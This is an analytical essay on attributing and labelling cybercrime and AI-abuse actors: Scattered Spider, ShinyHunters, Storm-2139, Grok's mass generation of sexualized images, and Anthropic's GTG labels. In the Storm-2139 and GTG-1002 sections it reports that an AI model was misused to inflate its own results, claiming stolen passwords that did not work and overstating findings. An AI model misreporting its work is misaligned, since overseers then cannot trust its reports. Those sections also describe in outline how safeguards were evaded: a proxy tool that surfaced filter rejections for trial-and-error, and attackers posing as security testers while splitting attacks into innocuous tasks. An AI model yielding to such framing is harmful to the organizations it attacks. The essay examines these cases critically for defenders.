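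In Britain, Thalha Jubair and Owen Flowers pleaded guilty in June 2026 to conspiring to attack Transport for London. Flowers also admitted conspiring to hack two American health care companies (Krebs, 2026, *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial*). Both received prison sentences in July (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Teenage TfL hackers sentenced to years in prison following Scattered Spider attacks*). That month, the US Justice Department announced the extradition of another alleged Scattered Spider member, a teenager (Muncaster, 2026, *Alleged Scattered Spider Member Extradited to US*).

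These convictions show that specific people carried out specific attacks together. Prosecutors did not have to prove that the defendants belonged to the same organization as everyone else labeled Scattered Spider.

The strongest evidence for a lasting core is a US indictment that has not gone to trial. Prosecutors allege that Jubair and others carried out 120 intrusions between May 2022 and September 2025, involving 47 American organizations and at least $115 million in ransom payments. If they are right, a connected set of people kept working for more than three years. Such a core could exist alongside the small independent teams that Group-IB observed.

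News reports quickly linked Scattered Spider to the 2025 attacks on the British retailers Marks & Spencer, Co-op and Harrods because the methods were similar. In May, Mandiant's *Defending Against UNC3944* (2025) stated that Google's analysts had not independently confirmed the connection. In July, British police arrested four people aged 17 to 20. Krebs's *UK Arrests Four in ‘Scattered Spider’ Ransom Group* (2025) cites sources who said that one of them was also a suspect in the 2023 attack on the casino company MGM Resorts. That would give the casino and retail attacks a person in common. But Group-IB thinks the people behind the retail attacks very probably had no direct connection with those behind 0ktapus.

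### What happened after the arrests

Google's analysts saw less activity from UNC3944 after arrests in 2024, but the drop does little to settle whether Scattered Spider is one gang or many separate teams. It seems to favor a single gang, because arresting a gang's leaders should stop its attacks or at least disrupt them badly, while arresting one of many teams should make little difference to the rest. However, Mandiant points out that criminals often pause after an arrest to avoid attention or change their tools, and unconnected teams might all do this after reading the same news story.

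In 2025, some of the activity continued under a new name. Hackers who called themselves "Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters" phoned employees and tricked them into connecting a malicious app to their company's Salesforce system, which stores customer records. They later threatened to publish data from about three dozen companies. Their name combined part of CrowdStrike's label with the names of two other groups that had named themselves.

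Krebs reports that the new group was thought to be a merger of the three, but members of all three already used many of the same chat channels. The new name may have been little more than a shared brand for some people who knew each other.

One of the three older names, ShinyHunters, has been especially durable. Sekoia's *Gotta Breach 'Em All! The Journey Of ShinyHunters* reports that the group has outlasted arrests, forum closures and the conviction of its founders. In September 2026, Dutch police arrested a man on suspicion of helping the group. *Dutch Police Arrest ‘Reformed’ Hacker in Shiny Hunters Investigation* (Krebs, 2026) reports that over the next few days, the remaining members stole sensitive data from the FBI and extorted the Russian ransomware group Cl0p.

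The group's public face, known as Rey, was then in custody in Jordan, and its website for leaking stolen data went offline in mid-October. Antipov (2026) reports in *ShinyHunters больше некому возглавить. Самозванцы уже делят хакерскую империю* that impostors were soon fighting over the name. A new leak site appeared on 23 November.

The security company Cyble judged that the real group was behind the new site. According to ThreatRoundup's *Cyble Sorts the Real ShinyHunters From the Copycats* (2026), the evidence included a forum account dating from 2020 and the group's signing keys. A signing key is a secret code that lets its holder sign messages so that others can verify the signature but not forge it. Control of a key is far better evidence of continuity than a name or a writing style, but it does not prove that the same people are in charge, because members can hand over a key and police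 can seize one. Cyble believed that police had already been using Rey's access.

There is no similar test for Scattered Spider, because CrowdStrike invented the name and analysts apply it to attacks that resemble earlier ones. They would count an imitator who copied the methods well enough as another member. ShinyHunters, by contrast, chose its own name and signed its own messages, so it makes sense to call someone else who uses the name an impostor.

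### Did the label change the hackers?

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that classifying people differs from classifying things such as quarks, because people may learn how others classify them and change in response. They may embrace the category, resist it, or start to behave as they think its members should. Experts then revise the category to fit the changed behavior, and the revised category affects people in turn. Hacking called this a looping effect. One of his main examples was multiple personality disorder, where patients reported more and more personalities as the diagnosis became better known.

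Parts of the loop are easy to find here. The hackers knew about the label, and some used half of it in their own name. Analysts later revised the category. Group-IB, for example, began describing a collective instead of a single group. But Group-IB was also correcting an earlier simplification, so its revision doesn't prove that the hackers had changed.

It is harder to show that the label changed what the hackers did. Mandiant suggests that UNC3944 may have attacked famous brands partly for prestige and news coverage, and Krebs's sources said that one of the people arrested in 2025 had given anonymous interviews as a member of the group. Both fit Hacking's idea. However, LAPSUS$ and ShinyHunters became famous under names that no security company had given them, so hackers in this community wanted attention anyway. The teams that spoke of Scattered Spider as a group they did not belong to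 had not adopted the label. I suspect CrowdStrike gave some of these hackers a better brand but not a new motive. Chat logs of hackers choosing targets to live up to the name would be evidence against this.

### Glamour, false credit and useful warnings

Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, and Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argue in Just Security that names like Scattered Spider glamorize criminals and mystify the public. They suggest alternatives such as Weak Weasel and Doofus Dingo. Easterly had already complained in a conference speech, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, that the industry gives villains "names that imply power and charisma". She and Martin also mock a newspaper headline about Scattered Spider and DragonForce, a ransomware operation, joining forces against Marks & Spencer. When they wrote, nobody yet knew whether the attackers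 were Scattered Spider.

Their complaint seems stronger for these hackers than for spies, who mostly want to stay unnoticed. I doubt that silly names would help much, because a teenage hacker might enjoy being called Doofus Dingo. Numbered labels would be harder to turn into a brand. When the hackers called themselves "Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters", they borrowed from the name Scattered Spider, not from the label UNC3944. But Google found that defenders had trouble remembering its numbered labels.

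False credit does more practical damage. ITPro's *Scattered Spider evolved massively in 2025* describes an "organization" that keeps evolving and splintering, and links it to the attacks on Marks & Spencer, Co-op and Jaguar Land Rover. Each attack added to the name's reputation, whoever was responsible, and a frightening reputation helps anyone demanding a ransom and attracts impostors. In autumn 2026, one ShinyHunters impostor advertised 335.9 million records supposedly taken from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Cyble thought the impostors were relisting old breaches, but a company named in such a claim still has to check it.

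The warnings issued under the label were still useful, whether or not it referred to a single group. Mandiant advised help desks to check a caller's identity on camera or in person before resetting a password, and to call back on a registered number before granting a risky request. It also recommended that companies stop sending security codes by text message. These precautions work against anyone who uses the same tricks.

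The label also let agencies collect new information in one place. Early on, attackers often called employees while posing as IT staff. The July 2025 update to the official advisory warned that attackers were now also posing as employees and calling the IT help desk. It added that they no longer seemed to use some of the domain name patterns in the original advisory, which was important for defenders still looking only for those patterns.

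The name probably helped police as well, since officers in several countries could find each other's reports under one heading. It is hard to say how much, because each prosecution still depended on connecting a real person to particular accounts and intrusions. The name was even less necessary for the defensive advice, nearly all of which could have appeared in an advisory called "Help-desk impersonation" without implying that a single gang was responsible, although fewer executives might have read it.

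## Storm-2139 and Grok: image abuse by a network and by a crowd

The Scattered Spider hackers had at least learned their methods from one another. Making a sexualized picture of a real person with AI takes much less skill than their hacking did, and the people who do it may have nothing in common except the tool. In 2024, sellers used stolen accounts to give customers access to Microsoft's image generator. Just over a year later, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, for an estimated three million sexualized images, often by typing a few words under someone's photo. The people in the pictures suffered similar harm in both cases, but only the sellers resembled a group that analysts could name.

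### A trade in stolen access

In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed prohibited images coming from the accounts of paying customers of its Azure OpenAI Service, which runs OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL-E. Someone had stolen the customers' API keys, which are strings of characters that programs use in place of a password. Microsoft labeled the people involved Storm-2139.

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes how the scheme worked. A user opened a program called de3u and typed a description of an image. De3u sent the request to a reverse proxy, a server that relays traffic to another service. The proxy passed the request to Microsoft with a stolen key, so that the request looked like a paying customer's. It then fetched the image, saved a copy on an Amazon server in Virginia and sent the image to the user. The system could also remove hidden data that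 marked the image as Microsoft's.

De3u was designed to stop Microsoft's software from rewriting users' prompts. It also showed users which prompts the content filter had rejected, so they could learn by trial and error which wording got through. Microsoft alleges that the defendants made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reports that the claims included computer fraud and racketeering. The judge allowed Microsoft to seize a website used in the scheme, and the filings became public on 10 January 2025, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024).

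Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four defendants in February 2025: Arian Yadegarnia ("Fiz") of Iran, Alan Krysiak ("Drago") of Britain, Ricky Yuen ("cg-dot") of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn ("Asakuri") of Vietnam. Microsoft had also identified people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

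The same statement divides Storm-2139 into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted the tools and supplied them to customers; and users, who made the images. The providers often offered several levels of service at different prices.

### How much of a group was it?

Microsoft has better evidence for these roles than for an organization, because it connects specific people to specific code, domain names and stolen keys. But the roles overlap. Microsoft's diagram of the network shows Yadegarnia, under the alias "Fiz", as a provider, but the complaint alleges that Yadegarnia also controlled the web page and code repositories for de3u. The complaint also merges creators and providers into one category, "Infrastructure Provider Defendants".

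Microsoft says little about how the defendants were connected, alleging only that at least two of them were "known associates of one another". Sharing de3u is weak evidence of a connection, because anyone who visited the web page could get the software. Yuen, Krysiak and Tấn each had their own version of the proxy. Yuen's was designed for Google's cloud service, and Microsoft does not list Yuen among the defendants who broke into Microsoft's service. Yuen's link to the others may be much like that between two groups that used Winnti. Two people who used the same running proxy would have a stronger connection, because someone had to keep that proxy supplied with stolen keys.

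Microsoft also had a legal reason to describe a single organization. It sued partly under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which targets people who run an "enterprise" through a pattern of crimes and lets a successful plaintiff collect triple damages. The complaint describes an "Azure Abuse Enterprise" whose members worked as a continuing unit. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's cases, includes one from June 2026 in which it used RICO to treat two malware families as one conspiracy because they relied on the same infrastructure, even though separate criminals had developed them. This use of RICO may be legally sound, but an analyst who reads "enterprise" as a finding about who worked with whom will overestimate the evidence.

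The reaction to the lawsuit is also ambiguous. On an anonymous message board, people guessed who the unnamed defendants were and posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Several suspected members then emailed the lawyers and blamed other people in the scheme. Microsoft presents the quarrel as evidence that its lawsuit disrupted the group. The quarrel suggests that some participants knew each other's aliases, but competing sellers would have had as much reason to inform on each other as members of one group, and onlookers could have written some of the posts.

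### Do the customers belong under the label?

One of the emails described a proxy with more than 3,500 users. Nobody has confirmed that number, but if it is roughly right, Microsoft's label covers a few suppliers and many more customers, who may never have spoken to each other.

Microsoft's allegations against the seven customers in the lawsuit differ. It accuses Does 4 to 7 of making sexual images of celebrities without consent. It accuses Does 8 to 10, who appear to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, of gaining access illegally, but says they did not appear to make anything that broke its content rules. Microsoft's list of members of the alleged enterprise includes Does 4 to 7 but not Does 8 to 10, although Microsoft says the list may be incomplete.

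Caltagirone and colleagues advise stating the problem before forming a group, which helps here. If the problem is theft from Microsoft's customers, whose accounts were charged for the images, all seven users belong in the activity cluster because all allegedly used stolen access, but Does 8 to 10 don't belong if the problem is sexual images made without consent. Neither grouping shows that any of the users shared the sellers' plans.

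An actor label should therefore cover only the suppliers, with a separate note of who used their service. Microsoft has done this elsewhere. It uses the label Storm-1152 for a Vietnamese business that sold fraudulent Microsoft accounts, and tracks one of the business's customers separately as Octo Tempest, its name for Scattered Spider. If Microsoft had grouped customers with their supplier, as it did with Storm-2139, the label would have wrongly implied that Scattered Spider was part of the account-selling business.

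Other catalogues describe Storm-2139 more simply than Microsoft did. Malpedia, a public catalogue of malware and attackers, calls it "a cybercrime group", and the AI Incident Database calls it a "Global Cybercrime Network" in the title of an entry. Neither description makes clear that the label includes people who only bought access.

In its case list, which runs to June 2026, Microsoft now also calls the operation FizzDogg. It reports seizing the domains used to sell access but mentions no judgment or arrest. Microsoft reports prison sentences in another case, so it would probably have mentioned a judgment or arrest in this one. No court appears to have tested the allegations, and the four named people remain defendants in a civil case.

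### A community without members

Anonymous forums fall between a network of sellers and an unconnected crowd. In January 2024, sexual AI images of the singer Taylor Swift spread widely online. Graphika, a company that studies online networks, traced them to a challenge on the message board 4chan, where users tried to get past the safeguards of image generators. The participants shared a meeting place and an aim, but people post on 4chan anonymously and can join a challenge by posting once, so the challenge had no defined membership. An analyst could accurately name the challenge as the source, but calling its participants a group would suggest that the same people would act together again.

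*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studied a 4chan board where people request such images and others make them. It found 24,105 sexual AI images and videos in threads from 41 days in early 2026. A small set of active producers kept the board going by encouraging requests and teaching newcomers. The most prolific made 780 items, about 3% of the total. Analysts could usefully track a producer like that as an individual, but most requesters are better described as visitors to a venue.

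Most of the tools on this board were open models, which people can run on their own computers. The Stable Diffusion family produced over 40% of the images, and the Wan model produced about two-thirds of the videos. When people run a model this way, no company can see their prompts or cut off their access, so investigators have to look at the board, its tutorials and the sites that host modified versions of the models. With a service like Grok, one company controls the model and every request passes through its systems.

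### How many images Grok made

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. X users can mention it in a public conversation, and it replies in the same thread. On 29 December 2025, X offered users a feature for altering real photos, according to The Independent. SpaceDaily reported that typical requests were "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes". X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing real people on 14 January.

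*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes how Grok made this kind of abuse easier. Previously, someone who wanted such an image had to find a suitable tool, upload a photo of the person, generate the image in private and then publish it somewhere else. On X, the photo was often already in the thread and Grok published the result there, so the user only had to write one short reply.

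Three studies measured the scale, but they counted different things. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, and The New York Times (2026) studied the first days of the feature. Fontana and colleagues collected their data after X introduced its restrictions. The 95% margins in the table are calculated from the sample sizes alone.

| Study | Images examined | What counted | Result | Sampling margin |
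|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million over 11 days | Sexualized images of men, women or children | 65%, or about 3 million | ±0.7 percentage points |
| The New York Times | Grok's posts over nine days | Sexualized images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million | Given as a minimum |
| Fontana and colleagues | 50,041 conversations from 19 February to 27 March 2026 | Explicit requests for intimate images of real people that Grok granted | 2.94% to 3.05% | ±0.15 percentage points |

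The CCDH classified its sample with the help of AI and found 12,995 sexualized images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaling this up to all 4.6 million images gives about 3,003,000, with a sampling margin of roughly 30,000 either way. The estimate for sexualized images of children is much less precise. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports 23,000, which corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample, so the margin is around 20%, or 4,500 images either way.

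Classification errors could easily be larger than these margins. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the CCDH also did not look at users' prompts or the original photos, or try to determine consent, so its count of three million may include pictures that people requested of themselves.

The gap between 65% and 41% comes largely from what each study counted. Almost two million of the CCDH's images showed women, which is close to the newspaper's minimum of 1.8 million.

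Fontana and colleagues used ten research accounts to check Grok's public replies at random times. Among the conversations in which Grok had made an image, an AI model flagged 2,643 as likely abuse. One person then reviewed every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526. The lower figure of 2.94% leaves out 57 of these, in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture. The researchers used a single reviewer to limit how many people had to look at the images, but reviewers can disagree about what is intimate. When three reviewers labeled the same test sample, their agreement was substantial but not complete.

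The CCDH counted all sexualized images to reach its figure of 65% of images, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests about real people to reach 3%, so the difference does not show that X's restrictions reduced the abuse. Fontana and colleagues have no comparable data from before the restrictions and acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the abuse rose or fell. They do show that it continued for weeks after X said it had taken steps to prevent it.

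By late January, according to The New York Times, Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had begun investigating whether the images broke local laws. Several countries banned Grok. Early in 2026, the European Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Fontana and colleagues described the Commission's investigation in November 2026 but did not mention a decision.

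### Why grouping by author fails

Microsoft had to work hard to identify the people behind the Storm-2139 accounts. On X, anyone could see which account had made a public request, and X could connect all the requests from one account, though the account might not show its owner's real name. Analysts could therefore attribute nearly every image to an account without understanding why there were suddenly so many.

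The 1,526 confirmed cases of abuse came from 839 users, about 4% of those who asked Grok for images. Nine of them were responsible for 20.3% of the cases, averaging about 34 each. Investigating those nine makes sense, but suspending them would have left almost four-fifths of the cases. Suspending all 170 users who appeared more than once would still have left 669 cases, or 44%. Some of the 669 people who appeared once had probably made other requests that the sample missed, so repeat users may account for more of the abuse than these figures suggest.

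The content of the requests does little to link accounts. About 54% of the cases involved replacing someone's clothes with a sexualized outfit. If each user either always or never asks for this, two cases from the same user would both involve it 54% of the time, compared with 29% for two cases from unrelated users (0.54 × 0.54). Porter's likelihood ratio is then about 1.9, far below the 2,000 for the private server in the earlier example. Many people can type "put her in a bikini" without having read each other's posts, and all the results will have Grok's style.

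### What to group instead

Investigators can best explain the January surge by grouping together all the images made with the new editing feature. They don't need a theory about who the users were or whether they knew each other. They can also test the explanation, because changing the feature should change the number of images. X changed it twice within three weeks, but only X has complete records of what happened next. Fontana and colleagues had asked X in late 2025 for data to study Grok's risks, and X refused.

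Grouping by prompt pattern helps the people who design safeguards. Fontana and colleagues used a language model to sort the requests into 11 types, then looked for types that occurred together more often than chance would predict. They measured this with the association strength:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{N\,c_{ij}}{c_i\,c_j}$$

Here *N* is the number of conversations, *c<sub>i</sub>* and *c<sub>j</sub>* are the numbers containing type *i* and type *j*, and *c<sub>ij</sub>* is the number containing both. Suppose that in 1,000 conversations, 200 ask for a costume and 100 ask for transparent material. If the two requests were unrelated, about 20 conversations would contain both. If 60 do, the association strength is 60/20, or 3.

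The requests formed four clusters. In the largest, users asked to remove clothes or make them more revealing. Another combined costume swaps with props, visual effects and changes of material. A third, small cluster covered changes to faces and bodies, and the fourth covered changes of pose. Three-quarters of the conversations combined at least two types of request. A filter that looks for words like "naked" would miss many of these requests, such as one to copy an outfit from one photo onto the person in another. To catch that, the filter would have to check both photos, the request and the result together.

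Network analysts usually call such clusters "communities", a term that can mislead readers in the same way as the Winnti and Scattered Spider labels. The clusters here are made up of types of request rather than people, and one person can make requests from all four in an afternoon.

Grouping by venue works best where people learn from each other, as they do in the Com, the chat groups behind much of Scattered Spider. A moderator who closes a 4chan thread of instructions can interrupt that learning. On X, requests could appear under almost any photo, so the venue was the whole platform and grouping by venue added little to grouping by feature.

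Incidents can also be grouped by the safeguard that was missing. X allowed an edit without checking whether it sexualized a real person, and the standalone Grok app reportedly still undressed people in images after X had restricted the feature on its own site. These failures share a group even though they involved different products. De3u belongs in a different one because its users bypassed a content filter that Microsoft had in place.

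### Blaming the users and blaming the provider

Attributing harm to "users" can distract from a company's own decisions. xAI was the model provider, the company that runs a model for others and can see how accounts use it. It released the editing feature on a public platform where users could reach strangers' photos with one click. Musk joined in at first by reposting bikini images of himself and others, including Bill Gates, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*.

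Victims could not rely on X to remove the images either. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier test in which researchers reported nude images to X. After three weeks, X had removed none of the images reported as non-consensual, but it had quickly removed those reported for copyright infringement.

The timing of the abuse is the best evidence against the provider. Users were presumably no more malicious on 29 December than a week earlier, but they now had a free tool that did in seconds what used to take several steps. Fontana and colleagues conclude that regulators should treat the abuse as a risk created by the platform as well as a series of individual offenses.

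However, Grok usually made the images because someone had chosen a person and asked, so blaming only the provider makes them sound like a malfunction. About 96% of the people in the study who requested images from Grok had no confirmed case of abuse, so access to the feature did not lead everyone to misuse it. The requester's identity can also matter a great deal to the victim. In the 4chan study, 56% of the images and videos showed people who were not celebrities, some apparently from the requesters' social circles. A woman whose colleague has requested such an image may need protection from that colleague, and fining the company will not provide it.

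The charge against the provider explains the scale of the abuse better than the charge against the users, which better explains why a particular person became a target. A company can be at fault for leaving out a safeguard while every user who exploited the gap is fully responsible for doing so.

How much effort the users needed is a reasonable guide to the provider's share of responsibility. Storm-2139's customers needed stolen keys and special software, and the 4chan users had to search for wording that would get past a filter. In early January, X's users needed only an account and a few words. By this measure, xAI bears more responsibility than Microsoft, but Microsoft still bears some, since thousands of harmful images allegedly came out of its service. As the plaintiff, Microsoft had little reason to dwell on why its filters had let them through.

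## Anthropic's GTG labels: attribution from a model provider's own records

Microsoft could investigate the Storm-2139 sellers because their customers' requests passed through its own service. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, is in a similar position when someone uses Claude to break into a computer system. It labels the people it catches with "GTG", for "Generative Threat Group", and a number. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes these labels as internal designators for "actors observed to be abusing AI".

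The labels cover very different things. GTG-50029 is one French-speaking hacktivist. GTG-54002 is an influence operation that Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency. GTG-50014 covers several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, who each seemed to have their own tools and ways of working. Anthropic treats them as one operation because their approaches and objectives were similar. The same kind of evidence made Scattered Spider look like a single gang.

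A GTG number also doesn't show how confident Anthropic is, whereas Mandiant's UNC numbers at least mark a cluster as uncategorized. The numbers can change, too. The actor that Anthropic called GTG-1002 in 2025 appears to be the same one it called GTG-10002 in its 2026 report.

### What a provider can and cannot see

Where a victim's logs show commands arriving at its machines, a model provider's logs can show the conversation behind those commands, including what the operator asked for, which tools the model ran and when. The provider also has the account's registration and payment details. In the GTG-10007 case, Anthropic worked out that two of the operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan, China, and that one was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a security company, details that a victim's server would be unlikely to reveal.

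Companies without such logs have to infer whether an attacker used AI. In October 2025, the security company Volexity judged that a group it tracked was using language models. According to The Stack, Volexity based this judgment on the group's nonsensical decisions, its pace and the variety of its campaigns, and accepted that no single clue was conclusive.

Account details are misleading if the account is stolen, because an analyst who trusts the billing records will blame the victim. GTG-50029 ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys and mixed its requests with the owners' requests. A ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

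Middlemen cause a similar problem. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) describes Anthropic's allegation that two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, secretly forwarded their customers' requests to Claude. A customer whose request was forwarded had no account with Anthropic and may not have known that Claude was answering.

Anthropic cannot see what an operator does with another company's model, or with an open model on a private computer. It also cannot track most material after an operator takes it out of Claude. Anthropic had to rely on outside research and data from other platforms to learn what happened to the propaganda in its influence cases.

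The logs can be wrong about what happened because they include the model's claims. During the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a critical discovery. An investigator who believed everything in the logs would have overcounted successful break-ins.

### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a few successful intrusions.

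The operators built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and connected it to ordinary open-source hacking tools. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses. They also split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

After an operator entered a target, Claude explored the target's systems, found a weakness, wrote code to exploit it and reported back. If the operator approved, Claude broke in, collected passwords and worked out which systems they opened. Operators also decided whether to use stolen passwords to go further into a network, and which data to take. Anthropic estimates in its web summary that a campaign needed perhaps four to six critical human decisions.

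Anthropic's best-known figure is that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but Anthropic does not define the unit of work. It gives times in its two worked examples. In one, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and a human for 2 to 10 minutes. In the other, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and a human for 5 to 20 minutes. The human share of the time in both examples is therefore between about 1% and 14%, while Anthropic puts the human share of total effort in the campaign at 10% to 20%.

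Neither figure seems to include the work of building the framework. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest and most human-intensive part. He thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without AI. These are all estimates of labor saved, and they do not reduce the responsibility of the operators, who chose the targets and approved the break-ins.

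### The evidence for a Chinese state group

Anthropic's web summary attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence". The full report states the attribution as fact, without giving a confidence level or describing the evidence.

Klein gave CyberScoop some of the reasons for the attribution. The attackers' infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored actors, and their targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The attackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said Anthropic had other evidence it could not disclose.

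The working hours are reasonable evidence of an office in China, but they barely help identify who paid for it. Suppose a team in China has a 90% chance of being idle on a Chinese holiday, and a team elsewhere has a 10% chance. If the team is idle that day, the likelihood ratio in favor of China is 9. But a private Chinese company would close for the holiday just as a state agency would, so the likelihood ratio between those two is about 1.

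The choice of targets is better evidence of state involvement, although criminals also attack banks and technology companies. The overlap in infrastructure could be the strongest evidence if it involved private servers, or nearly worthless if it involved rented addresses that many people use. Anthropic has not published enough for outsiders to tell which it was, so its high confidence may be justified, but readers cannot check it.

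Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could build their own, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. Her objection looks weaker now that Anthropic has caught Chinese-speaking hackers and suspected Russian spies relying heavily on Claude. If Chinese AI companies were also passing their customers' requests to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, Chinese hackers could easily have preferred it for the same reasons.

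Others soon repeated the claim without its confidence level. In November 2025, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) wrote to Anthropic about Chinese "state-sponsored cyber actors" without qualification. Graham (2025), Anthropic's witness at a hearing the next month, called the campaign "CCP-sponsored" on an official form, naming the Chinese Communist Party instead of the state.

Two catalogues were more careful. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* lists the attacks as a campaign and attributes them to a "likely China nexus" actor. The AI Incident Database files BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) under an incident title that includes the GTG-1002 label and the words "State-Linked" and "Reportedly".

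### The missing indicators

Many security researchers were annoyed that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as server addresses and malicious files that other defenders can search for. Murray (2025) points out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that organizations could not use the report to check whether the same attackers had broken into their systems. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on.

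Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology companies, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to make them public.

This answers only part of the complaint. Only Anthropic's partners could search their networks, and independent researchers had no way to test the link to China. Some indicators would have helped little, because the attackers relied on standard tools that legitimate testers also use. Their server addresses would have been more helpful. Anthropic seems to have accepted some of the criticism, since its September 2026 report includes indicators for several cases.

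### GTG-20006 and Midnight Blizzard

One of those cases is GTG-20006, an espionage operation against more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. One operator was a Russian speaker who used the name "JackPoterz". The attackers stole drone technology, copied diplomats' email and took over WhatsApp accounts. They also compromised companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to pages that offered malware.

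The attackers had AI agents test their malware against security products and rewrite it until it was no longer detected. This could make malware less useful for attribution. TrendAI gives custom malware a high score on the assumption that attackers will reuse it, but an operator with agents like these can rebuild it with little effort.

Anthropic calls its attribution "consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard", Microsoft's name for the Russian actor also known as APT29. To attribute GTG-20006 to the Russian government, a reader has to accept three separate claims.

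| Claim | Who makes it | Published basis |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 is the actor that Microsoft calls Storm-2945 | Anthropic, by implication | The same hotel Wi-Fi campaign and similar malware |
| Storm-2945 is part of Midnight Blizzard | Microsoft | Similar phishing, email theft and choice of victims |
| Midnight Blizzard belongs to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR | The US and British governments | Neither company discusses the evidence |

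The first claim is well supported. Anthropic identifies the hotel attacks as the campaign that Microsoft (2026) calls CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic lists CloudSyncSvc among the attackers' malware, and Microsoft found malware that installed itself as "Cloud Sync Service" and was controlled from a panel called "CloudSync Console". Both companies also describe malware that stops a victim's security software from updating. Unrelated attackers might share one of these features, but probably not all of them.

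The second claim is less certain. Microsoft describes Storm-2945 as a "sub-cluster" of Midnight Blizzard and gives no confidence level. It bases this partly on their shared use of device code phishing, in which the victim enters a code on a genuine Microsoft page and unknowingly approves the attacker's login. Microsoft acknowledges that other attackers also use this technique.

Eight days before Microsoft's report, the security company ReliaQuest had already seen the attackers using some of the same domain names. Capraro, Vaughn and colleagues (2026), in ReliaQuest's *DNS Poisoning Tactics Expand to Hospitality Wi-Fi*, found the methods similar to those of APT28, which works for Russian military intelligence rather than the SVR. They did not attribute the campaign to APT28, because they had found no shared servers, reused code or careless mistakes to connect the two. Among the differences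 they noticed was that the hotel attackers redirected every request for a web address, whereas an earlier APT28 campaign had redirected only selected ones.

Much of the evidence was therefore consistent with either of two Russian agencies being responsible. "Consistent with" is weak because it covers only the numerator of Porter's likelihood ratio and leaves open how likely the same evidence would be if someone else were responsible.

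The agreement between Anthropic and Microsoft adds less evidence than it seems to because their attributions may not be independent. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with its investigation, and Anthropic later compared its own attribution with Microsoft's report. If each company had independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20, the combined ratio would be 400, but it would still be 20 if both relied on the same evidence. Neither company explains what they shared.

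Press reports made both comparisons sound more certain. For example, it-daily wrote that ReliaQuest "attributes the attack methods" to APT28, and CyberScoop described GTG-20006 as "matching behaviors linked to Midnight Blizzard". A catalogue could avoid overstating the link by recording that GTG-20006 overlaps with Storm-2945, which Microsoft places within Midnight Blizzard. Listing GTG-20006 as an alias of Midnight Blizzard would go further than Anthropic does, and would attribute years of other Russian espionage to one set of Claude users.

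### Does technical range still show who is dangerous?

Analysts have often treated a wide range of techniques as a sign of a skilled and well-funded attacker. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined whether this inference still holds when AI can supply the skill. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, selecting accounts with enough detail to analyze. They summarized each account's activity, extracted the techniques and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, which produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

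They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, how much the model contributed and the actual or potential impact. They added these parts together because multiplying them would give a score of zero whenever one was missing, even for someone who had built working malware but had no known victim.

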